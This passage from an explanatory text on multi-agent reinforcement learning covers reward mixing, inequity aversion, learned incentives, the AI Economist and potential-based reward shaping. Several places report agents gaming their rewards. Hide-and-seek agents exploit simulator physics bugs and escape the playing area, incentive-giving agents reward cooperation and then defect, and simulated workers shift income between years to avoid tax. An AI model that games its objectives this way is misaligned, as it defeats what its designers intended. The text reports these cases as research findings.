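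An agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It receives 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If the agents play single rounds and each maximises its own reward, both will learn to defect and receive 1, although each would receive 3 if both cooperated. Better exploration wouldn't help, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In the climbing game, by contrast, the outcome that the agents missed was also a Nash equilibrium.

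### A stake in the other agent's reward

One remedy is to train each agent on a mix of both agents' payoffs, where a payoff is the number the game itself gives an agent. Each agent's reward is then (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times the other's. At w = 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at w = 0.5 both payoffs count equally.

| This agent | Other agent | Reward at w = 0 | Reward at w = 0.3 | Reward at w = 0.5 |
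|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a defector, cooperating gives a reward of 5w and defecting gives 1, so the two are level at w = 0.2 and cooperating is better above that. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 5(1 − w), which are level at w = 0.4. Between these values, each agent does best to choose the opposite of what the other chooses. Two agents with w = 0.3 will probably end up with one cooperating and the other exploiting it. Their payoffs then add up to 5, which is better than 2 but short of the 6 they would get if both cooperated. (OpenAI Five, the team trained for Dota 2, mixed each agent's own reward with the team's in a proportion that changed during training.)

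Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate the smallest share of future rewards that agents must sign over to each other, in a binding contract, to resolve a dilemma. They count a dilemma as resolved only if cooperating is the best choice for every agent whatever the others do, which is a stronger condition than a Nash equilibrium. With two agents, the arithmetic is the same as for mixing, because each keeps a share s of its own payoff and receives 1 − s of the other's. The largest s that resolves the dilemma is the game's self-interest level, which is 0.6 for the game above. In their example, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, and the self-interest level is 0.75.

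Larger groups usually have to share more. In one of their games, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and gives the other n − 1 agents a total of 3, split equally. If every agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, a cooperator loses only s and gets back 3(1 − s)/(n − 1). Cooperating is therefore worthwhile as long as s is no more than 3/(n + 2). This limit is 0.6 for three agents and 0.25 for ten.

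The transfers can be much smaller if the agents know who affects whom. Suppose ten agents stand in a circle and each one's cooperation gives the whole benefit of 3 to one neighbour. Each agent then needs to transfer reward only to the agent that can help it, and can keep 0.75 of its own reward however large the circle is. Willis and colleagues find the best set of transfers by linear programming, with one condition for each agent and each combination of the others' choices. With 17 agents, the program has about 1.1 million conditions, and a laptop solved it in 86 seconds. The time roughly tripled with each extra agent, so 30 agents would take about four years.

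This calculation needs a table of payoffs, which nobody can write out for a game with many states. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) instead estimates the self-interest level by training agents in three environments from a collection called Melting Pot.

### Guilt, envy and fines

A designer can also make unequal rewards unpleasant for the agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a model of human fairness from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N agents, where rᵢ is agent i's own payoff, the agent learns from

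uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other agents j. The first penalty applies when others have more than agent i, and the second when they have less. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these penalties envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt reduces the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 5 − 5β, so cooperating with a cooperator is better once β exceeds 0.4. But guilt doesn't make cooperating with a defector more attractive, and envy makes it less attractive. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, so the agents still have to find the better one.

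Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in two simulated worlds where five agents earn 1 for each apple they collect. Since agents collect apples at different times, the penalties compare running totals in which older rewards count for less and less. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers if the agents take every apple. In both worlds, an agent can fine another, which subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the other agent's.

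Selfish agents did badly in both. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning was the quickest way to reduce their guilt, because it produced apples for the others. Envy did not help, since fining an agent that doesn't clean does little to teach it to clean.

Harvest gave almost the opposite result. Guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five could keep the orchard alive by fining those that took too much. However, the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained.

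In both cases, the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty. Stripping an orchard hurts everyone much later, while the penalty gives the agent a signal as soon as it takes the apple. The altered reward therefore changed which actions were worth taking and also made them easier to learn, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects.

### Agents that pay each other

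The designer has to choose α and β, and the right choice differed between the two worlds. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), the agents themselves learn what to reward. Each has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs how much reward to give each of them.

An incentive works only by changing what the recipient learns, so the agent giving it can't judge its effect from what happens next. Training therefore takes two episodes at a time. After the first, the recipients update their policies, counting the incentives as part of their reward, and then play the second with the updated policies. The giver calculates how a slightly different incentive would have changed the recipient's update, and how that would have changed the giver's own payoff in the second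 episode. It then adjusts its incentive function to increase that payoff minus a penalty for the amount it gave.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a game called Escape Room. An agent that goes through the door receives 10, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. The best possible total is therefore 9 for two agents, and 8 in a three-agent version where two have to pull the lever. Agents that could reward each other came close to both totals in 20 runs. Selfish agents without such rewards ended with a negative total, because they stayed where they were or all headed for the door. Adding "give a reward" to their ordinary actions worked only some of the time, since a standard algorithm counts only the benefits of giving a reward that arrive within the same episode.

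In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent came to specialise in cleaning, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the first for cleaning. Together they did almost as well as agents trained by a central algorithm to maximise their joint reward. Late in training, the harvester rewarded a test agent for firing its cleaning beam even when it missed, probably because the harvester's real partner no longer missed, so it no longer needed to distinguish hits from misses.

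### A planner that sets taxes

A planner outside the group can also set the incentives. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a planner learns to set tax rates for a simulated economy while the workers learn to earn income in it. The workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some earn more than others from each house, and each worker's reward rises with after-tax income and falls with labour. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is split equally among the workers.

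As the workers and the planner learn, each changes the other's task. To manage this, Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced the cost of labour and then taxes. They began with nearly random tax rates so that the workers learned to respond to many different rates before the planner started to optimise.

The planner's goal was to maximize either an average of the workers' rewards that gave more weight to those with low incomes, or equality multiplied by productivity. With four workers, the learned taxes scored over 8% higher on the first goal and over 12% higher on the second than taxes set by a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

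Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anybody else. In the simulation, however, when the rate on high incomes rose, the best builder bought fewer materials, so the gatherers earned less too. In a simpler economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as the formula, which is good evidence that the learning method works. The workers also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets, and the planner did better than the formula despite this.

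Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the tax rates to any real economy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the tax systems holds only if people cannot respond in ways the model leaves out, such as emigrating. But *The AI Economist* (2020), the first paper on the project, reports that a learned policy was also effective in experiments with human participants.

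The ranking also depends on whose welfare counts, and how. Saez's taxes always scored higher than a simplified version of the US federal income tax on the first goal, but often scored lower on the second. Training cannot settle which goal is right. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma. Willis and colleagues add up everyone's rewards, but point out that a designer might care only about the worst-off agent. By that standard, cooperating with a defector is harmful because it lowers the smallest payoff from 1 to 0.

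A sum can also hide an unfair division. Willis and colleagues describe a dilemma where one agent's payoffs are three times the other's. When both cooperate they earn 9 and 3, and one set of transfers that makes them cooperate leaves each with 6, to which the first agent might well object. But the contract needs only part of that transfer to work, and the agents can agree in advance to divide the remaining 4 differently, for instance to end up with 8 and 4.

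People outside the group are harder to include in the welfare measure. Firms that agree to keep prices high, for example, have solved a social dilemma among themselves at their customers' expense. A designer can add the customers' losses to the measure, but only if someone thinks of them. For economic policy, Zheng and colleagues recommend code that anyone can inspect, so that people can at least debate the choice of whose welfare to count. A designer who leaves the rewards alone still makes a choice, which is to accept whatever outcome selfish agents reach.

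### Agents outside the scheme

Agents with unaltered rewards can also exploit an agent whose rewards have been altered. Suppose an agent with w = 0.5 plays the prisoner's dilemma against a selfish agent that always defects. When it cooperates, its payoff is 0 but its reward is 2.5, because it gets credit for half of the other agent's payoff of 5. Defecting would give it a reward of only 1, so it will never learn to stop cooperating. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", and guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

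The agents that reward each other have the reverse problem. When Yang and colleagues paired one of these agents with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected against it. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such misuse.

A binding contract offers some protection, since no agent has to share rewards with one that hasn't signed. It requires a way to enforce the contract and a currency that all the agents value equally. Another approach is to leave each agent's goal unchanged and rely on repeated play, where an agent that defects now may lose cooperation later. Suppose the other agent plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying its opponent's last move. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while defecting forever is worth 5 + 9 = 14. *Learning to cooperate in a changing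 world* (2026) derives conditions under which reinforcement learning leads selfish agents to cooperate because they value the future enough.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so selfish learners may not find something better. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to guide them with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best response to a fixed opponent unchanged. They took the potentials from the Pavlov strategy, which cooperates if both agents chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise. If two agents follow it without random exploration, the future is worth 30 after their actions match and 28 after they differ.

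In the game Babes and colleagues used, the reward for exploiting a cooperator is 4. An agent that defects once against Pavlov gets 4 and then 1 in the round of punishment. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 4 + 0.9 = 4.9, while cooperating in both rounds is worth 3 + 2.7 = 5.7. If the reward for exploitation is 5 instead, defecting is worth 5.9 and Pavlov no longer deters it. Babes and colleagues note that this version requires a strategy that remembers two rounds.

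Each pairing played 40,000 rounds in each of 1,000 runs, and the payoffs are averages over the last 5,000 rounds. The lower quartile is the payoff that three quarters of the runs exceeded.

| Strategy | Against a Q-learner, lower quartile | Against a Q-learner, median | Against an agent that always cooperates, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| Tit for tat | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
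| Q-learning | 1.51 | 2.78 | 3.97 |
| Q-learning with shaping | 2.25 | 2.79 | 3.97 |

Shaping hardly changed the median, but it made bad outcomes less common. The shaped agent still learned to exploit an opponent that always cooperates, which tit for tat can't do. But the benefit depended on the learning rates. If the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to it first and loses the advantage.

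Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, got selfish agents to cooperate without any extra reward. An ordinary learner treats each game separately. Their learning-aware agent remembers a long series of games, during which its co-player keeps learning, and maximises its own total payoff over the series. If defecting now will teach the co-player to defect later, the resulting loss reduces that total.

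A single action has only a tiny effect on what a co-player learns, because the co-player usually updates its policy from many games played in parallel. The new algorithm credits each action with later payoffs in all the parallel games, not just the one where it was taken, and adds up these small effects. Agents trained with two other algorithms, which weighted the effects wrongly, ended up defecting against each other.

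Against an ordinary learner, the learning-aware agent learns to extort. It behaves so that the learner earns more by cooperating, but keeps the larger share for itself. When two extorting agents meet, each pressures the other to cooperate, and both end up cooperating fully. This cooperation emerged only when the training group included ordinary learners. A group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting, because none of them could watch another learn from its actions.

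The method also worked in a two-agent version of Cleanup, where learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less often. Learning-aware agents exploited ordinary learners by leaving most of the cleaning to them. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other algorithms.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with long memories against a varied set of co-players, using standard reinforcement learning with no special update rule. The agents learned to adapt within an episode, which made them vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they put on each other again led to cooperation.

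*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning made language-model agents opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced models, although the agents started out cooperative. Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that takes the opponent's learning into account, raised the joint payoff in three two-player dilemmas, and the agents still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) presents an agent that is also intended to cooperate while resisting exploitation. It learns only from its own reward and builds a model of its opponent.

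### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Mixing the agents' rewards doesn't help in pure competition, where there is no joint gain to reach. If one agent's payoff is r, the other's is −r, and giving the other's payoff a weight of w produces a reward of (1 − w)r − wr = (1 − 2w)r. When w is below 0.5, this only scales the reward down, so the agent's preferences between outcomes stay the same. At w = 0.5, the reward is always zero. The designer can usually keep a plain reward for winning or losing, as in AlphaGo Zero, and the task will get harder as the opponents improve.

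Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI gave two teams opposite rewards in a simulated game of hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could push the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but received no direct reward for doing so. Neither team received a reward during the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite.

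At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using a ramp, and 10 million episodes later the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before building. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box first.

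Such a series may eventually stop, and in other games it may cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Baker and colleagues doubted that their environment would produce a seventh stage. Fewer stages appeared when episodes varied less, and agents trained with much smaller batches of experience never learned to lock the ramps.

The reward is also a poor measure of progress here, because a team can improve and still earn less reward if its opponents improve faster. Baker and colleagues therefore gave the trained agents five tests, such as finding their way back to a starting point or placing boxes on marked sites. On three of the five, the agents learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher than untrained ones. They had learned to build shelters during the game, but they learned the shelter-building test slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

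Agents could ride boxes only because a quirk in the simulation let them push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. Other agents exploited errors in the simulated physics, and some hiders escaped from the playing area behind a screen of boxes. The reward for staying hidden suited the game, but it also rewarded every way of staying hidden that the simulator allowed. Baker and colleagues included a penalty of −10 for straying too far outside the area, but a designer can write such a penalty only for an exploit that someone has predicted or observed.

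## Can extra rewards speed up learning without changing the goal?

Extra rewards can help when the task reward is too rare to learn from, but they can also lead an agent away from its task, as happened with the bicycle. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that cannot do this. They traced several well-known failures to rewards that lacked this form and showed how to use distances and subgoals to build rewards that have it.

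The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward, where γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that, as long as Φ stays fixed, the policies that are optimal with the extra reward are exactly the ones that are optimal without it.

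### A loop that earns nothing

Suppose state A has a potential of 0, state B has a potential of 10, and γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B gives an extra reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, but this comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9. The discounted sum over one loop is 9 − 9 = 0, so an agent that starts in A gains no extra reward by going round the loop, however many times it repeats it.

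Suppose the designer instead gives a flat bonus of 9 for entering B. Each loop earns another 9, so looping forever has a return of 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47. If a goal with a task reward of 20 lies one step beyond B, the returns from A are as follows.

| Behaviour | Task reward alone | With the flat bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B, then to the goal | 18 | 27 | 18 |
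| Loop between A and B forever | 0 | 47 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the agent gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. A bonus that gave 10 for every step in B would have a similar effect, since the agent could stay there. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast between rewarding the level of Φ and rewarding an increase in it. Under potential-based shaping, the agent loses 1 for each step it waits in B.

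The γ in the formula is easy to leave out. If the extra reward were just Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a loop would give +10 and then −10, but discounting would reduce the −10 to −9. The agent would gain 1 per loop, a small amount that could still outweigh the reward for reaching a distant goal.

### Why it works

The shortest proof, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out along with its conditions, cancels terms along the agent's path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted extra rewards are

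[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. After N steps, all that remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows. The extra rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. An agent that starts in B gets 10 less than it would from the task reward alone, whether it goes to the goal (10 instead of 20) or loops forever (−10 instead of 0).

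Since every policy loses the same amount, the order of the policies and the gaps between them don't change. The shaped reward and the task reward are therefore unhackable with respect to each other, as Skalse and colleagues define the term. Within each state s, shaping also lowers the optimal Q-value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

### What the "only if" half means

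Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward certain to preserve the optimal policies when the designer assumes nothing about the environment or the task reward. Any other bonus fails to preserve them in at least one Markov decision process (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

That process may not be the one the designer cares about. In the example with the goal beyond B, an agent in B can take the 20 at once or go round again, which with a flat bonus of b is worth 0.9 × (b + 18). This exceeds 20 only if b is above about 4.2, so a flat bonus of 4 would do no harm. If the goal were worth 10, the limit would be about 2.1 and the same bonus would keep the agent looping. The designer needs to know the layout and the task reward to tell which case applies, but a potential is safe without that knowledge. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and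 Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the original theorem by identifying, for each given task, every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies.

### When the episode ends

The proof relied on the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinking to zero, which it can't do if the episode ends after a few steps. In the corridor with a side door, leaving by the door is worth 1, while the goal, one step further on, is worth 9. Suppose the designer gives both end states the same potential, 100. Leaving by the door is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, and reaching the goal is worth 9 + 0.81 × 100 = 90. (The potential of the starting square lowers both values by the same amount.) The agent therefore learns to leave by the door instead of going to the goal.

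The formula normally adds a state's potential to the agent's reward when the agent enters that state, then subtracts it on the next step. At the end of an episode there is no next step, so the agent keeps the extra reward, and it keeps more if it finishes sooner. The standard remedy is to give every terminal state a potential of 0. Bahrpeyma credits a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ with showing that breaking this rule can change what the agent learns to do. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) applies the rule to time limits as well. If the training program stops an episode after 200 steps, the state where it stops also needs a potential of 0.

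### Shaping as a set of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that an agent that stores its Q-values in a table can get the same help from its starting values, without any extra rewards. Suppose one Q-learning agent starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping rewards, while a second receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) as its entry for every action in state s. If both go through the same experiences, the second agent's entries always exceed the first's by Φ(s).

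To see why, suppose this is true before some step. The first agent corrects its entry by α times

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second agent receives no shaping reward, but its best entry for s′ is higher than the first agent's by Φ(s′), and its old entry for s is higher by Φ(s). Its ordinary update therefore includes the same two terms, γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s). Both agents' entries for s change by the same amount, so the difference between them remains Φ(s).

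The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, as greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann agents do, because adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in a state doesn't affect the comparison. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because Wiewiora assumes that both agents have the same sequence of experiences. This objection seems too strong for agents that store Q-values in tables. After identical experiences, the two agents choose each next action with the same probabilities, so any sequence of experiences is equally likely for both.

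The equivalence helps show what a good potential does. In the chain of twenty states, suppose the designer sets each state's potential to its true value under the best policy. Every step forward, including the last, then has a total reward of exactly 0, and every step back has a negative total reward. A greedy agent that starts with a table of zeros and breaks ties at random tries "back" at most once in each state. It needs at most 230 actions to reach the end, like R-max, and about 125 on average, compared with about two million for random play. A designer who knew the true values would not need to train an agent, so real potentials are rough guesses. Their help is also temporary. If the agent keeps exploring without finding any task reward, it gradually learns that the shaping rewards cancel out, just as an unshaped agent would overwrite optimistic starting values with zeros.

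Wiewiora concludes that a designer whose agent uses a table should set the starting values directly instead of using shaping. Shaping is more useful with a neural network, where the designer can't easily set the initial output for each state. With a network, shaping and setting starting values are only loosely equivalent, because an update for one state also changes the network's values for others.

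### Several agents

In a stochastic game, a designer can give each agent its own potential function or shape the rewards of only some agents. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that neither choice changes the Nash equilibria. Shaping subtracts Φᵢ(s₀) from agent i's return whatever policy it chooses. This subtracts the same amount from both sides of the inequality that defines an equilibrium, so the inequality holds with shaping exactly when it holds without it. Agent i's shaping doesn't enter the other agents' rewards, so their inequalities don't change either.

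But most games have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. A single Q-learner that meets the conditions of the convergence theorem reaches the optimal values from any starting table, so a potential only affects how long that takes. Several independent learners have no such guarantee. Each learner's early choices determine what the others experience and learn to expect, and shaping changes those choices just as a different starting table would.

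Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a two-agent game. The first agent decides whether the pair goes to a safe state, which leads to a reward of 9, or to a risky one. In the risky state, each agent picks one of two actions, and they receive 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Both ways of matching are equilibria, and so is playing safe. Mismatching isn't an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by switching to the safe state.

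The agents used Q-learning with an ε-greedy policy and no discounting. A good potential function gave 5 to the starting state, 10 to the risky state and 15 to the state the agents reached by matching. A poor one gave the 15 to the state they reached by mismatching instead. A fourth group received flat bonuses, including 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for mismatching. Devlin and Kudenko ran each experiment for 100,000 episodes and repeated it 100 times.

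| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, in 72% of cases |
| Good potential | To match, in 100% of cases |
| Poor potential | To play safe; matching fell to 0% |
| Flat bonuses | To mismatch |

The flat bonuses made mismatching the best outcome, earning 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while matching earned 10 + 10 = 20. Under the poor potential, the extra rewards in every episode added up to −5, so mismatching was still the worst choice. The agents didn't settle on it, but they never learned to match either. The potential drew them towards mismatches in the risky state, which probably made the safe state look better to the first agent. The agents settled on the safe state after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents needed 29,000 to converge, so the poor potential would look better than none if only the speed of convergence were measured.

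A bad potential can slow down learning for a single agent, and with several agents it can also lead to a permanently worse result. Potentials over states have no effect in some coordination problems. In the climbing game, every joint action starts from the same state and ends the episode, so shaping lowers all the rewards equally and the agents still settle for a reward of 7 instead of 11.

### Potentials from plans

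A designer who can't guess a number for each state may still be able to describe the task in outline. In Devlin and Kudenko's *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016), a planning program takes a list of high-level actions, such as moving to a room or taking a flag, with the conditions and effects of each, and works out a plan. Each state in the plan gets a potential proportional to how far along the plan it is. The agent still has to learn the individual movements.

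In the test, two agents had to collect six flags spread over several rooms and then go to an exit. Once both had left, each received a reward of 100 for every flag the pair had collected. Each agent could see only its own position and the flags it had picked up. Agents with a joint plan, which divided the flags between them in advance, consistently learned to collect all six. Over 30 runs, they did significantly better than every group without a joint plan.

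The planner could also make a separate plan for each agent as if it were alone. Both plans included all six flags, so once one agent had taken a flag, the other couldn't complete the next step of its own plan and earned no more rewards for progress. Typically, the first agent learned to go straight to the exit while the second collected everything. The pair still received the full reward of 600, but later, so the reward's discounted value was lower. These conflicting plans still led to significantly better results than no shaping.

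Devlin and Kudenko tried two ways of reducing the conflict. The first was optimistic initialisation, with all Q-values starting at 600. Most groups learned better policies, but more slowly, and the agents with separate plans still fell short of those with a joint plan. With twelve flags, this method took so long that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run. Their second method was to give each agent a plan for only four or five of the six flags. Agents learned faster when their plans overlapped less, but reducing the overlap requires someone to coordinate the agents, which separate plans were meant to avoid.

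With twelve flags and a third agent, agents without shaping did much worse than in the two-agent version, while those with plans did about as well. Separate plans worked better than one might expect because the third agent started in the middle, and most flags were now clearly closest to one agent.

When an agent left its plan, it kept the potential of the last planned state it had visited, so it could explore without a penalty. The potential therefore depended on the agent's past as well as its current state. The theorem for fixed potentials doesn't quite cover this case, but Devlin and Kudenko's later theorem on changing potentials does.

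### Does it make learning faster?

None of the proofs above shows that shaping speeds up learning, and Wiewiora warned that it can slow learning down. If the starting values are too low, the number of steps an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are high enough and nothing in the environment is random, the number grows only polynomially. Since a potential has the same effect as a set of starting values, a badly chosen potential can change the growth from polynomial to exponential.

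Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved that prior knowledge can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. Their algorithm keeps a model of the environment and gives itself a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. The designer supplies a rough estimate of each state's value, and the true value must be no more than a known factor β times that estimate. The algorithm uses the estimates to reduce the bonuses, and it caps its own value for each state at β times the designer's estimate. If this cap shows that an action can't lead anywhere good enough, the agent soon stops taking it and no longer visits states it could reach only through such actions.

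The benefit therefore depends on how many states the estimates rule out. Gupta and colleagues measure regret, the total reward the agent loses over all episodes by not acting optimally. Ignoring smaller terms and logarithms, their bound grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states and the number of episodes. If the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the estimates rule out one half, it would need about half as many episodes to reduce its average loss per episode to a given level. In simulated mazes, the algorithm did better than the same method without the estimates, and the gain was larger in a maze with a useless branch than in a single corridor with nothing to rule out.

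This is good evidence that knowledge of the values helps, but the algorithm doesn't use potential-based shaping, because it never adds the estimates to the reward as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It also loses the original theorem's unconditional guarantee of safety, since an estimate that is too low by more than the factor β could make the algorithm miss the best route. Gupta and colleagues simulated the estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors, so the estimates were better than most designers could supply. Gupta and colleagues also remark that designers rarely use potential-based shaping in practice. Most write rewards by hand and accept the risk of changing the best policy.

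Müller and Kudenko found that adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can affect whether potential-based shaping succeeds. In theory the constant is irrelevant, because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount and so can't affect which policy is best.

In their first task, the agent had to cross a 25 × 25 grid to a goal with a reward of 1, with γ = 0.95. The potential rose from 0 to 1 as the agent got closer, so it pointed toward the goal everywhere. Q-values started at −1, 0 or 1, and for each starting value, only one of the constants they tried led the agent to the best policy within 250,000 steps. When Q-values started at 1, that constant was −1.

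Wiewiora's equivalence explains why. The agent behaves as if its starting values were the entries in its table plus the potentials. A table of ones with potentials from 0 to 1 is therefore equivalent to starting values between 1 and 2, which are higher than any return possible in the task. The agent has to try actions repeatedly to bring these values down, and it loses the guidance from the potentials as it does so. Subtracting 1 from the potentials puts the starting values between 0 and 1, where the true values lie.

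The constant made as much difference with neural networks. In the cart-pole task, the agent received 1 for every step the pole stayed up, and the potential was higher the closer the pole was to upright. Agents with the original potentials, or with a constant added, learned faster and better than agents without shaping. When Müller and Kudenko subtracted a constant instead, the agents scored close to zero. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 100 from the potential of every non-terminal state adds only 1 to the reward for an ordinary step, but 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls, because the terminal state keeps its potential of 0. Balancing forever is still worth more than falling immediately, about 200 compared with 101, but an untrained agent discovers the reward for falling first.

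In the mountain-car task, the agent loses 1 on every step until its car gets out of a valley. Subtracting 100 gave the best results. This added 1 per step, which cancelled the constant penalty, so the agent could more easily tell whether it was gaining speed. A shift that suits one task can therefore ruin another, depending on the sign of the task reward.

The same correction was less reliable on the grid when the agent received a reward of −1 per step. The formula gave potentials around −20, which made any end to an episode attractive to the agent, including running out of time. In some runs the agent learned the best policy very quickly, but in others it got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

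The size of the potentials matters too. If the goal is worth 1 and the state before it has a potential of 20, the final step has a total reward of −19, and the agent at first learns to avoid it. The extra reward can also be negative when the potential rises only slightly. At γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 10 to one of 11 gives 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. Müller and Kudenko therefore used potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that each step forward raises the potential by enough to outweigh the discount.

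For teams, the clearest evidence comes from *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026). Two or four agents move around a grid with buttons that open doors, and each has its own task, such as reaching one marked square and then another. The task reward is 0 until every agent has finished, and then 1. Yalcinkaya and colleagues gave each agent a potential of 0 until it finished its own task, and 1 after that. They trained teams with and without this shaping, among other variations, using five random seeds for each.

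Without shaping, every version of the system found only poor solutions in all four layouts. With shaping, the best two-agent teams in one layout completed 86% of new sets of tasks like those in training, and the best four-agent teams in a similar layout completed 74%. The agents learned to hold doors open for each other, although the extra reward was only for finishing their own tasks.

However, the paper's shaping formula leaves a finished agent with a potential of 1 in the last state of an episode, where the terminal condition requires 0. An agent could therefore gain by finishing its own task even if doing so somewhat lowered the team's chances of success, so the proof that shaping preserves the goal doesn't strictly apply. The reported success rates count only episodes in which every agent finished, so the improvement is real, but part of it may come from a reward that doesn't meet the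 theorem's conditions.

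## What happens when the extra reward changes during learning?

The proof that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy assumes that every state keeps the same potential throughout training. Designers often have reasons to change the potentials. If they come from the agent's estimates of how good each state is, they should improve as the estimates do. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states should shrink as those states become familiar, and a person who gives advice may revise it after watching the agent.

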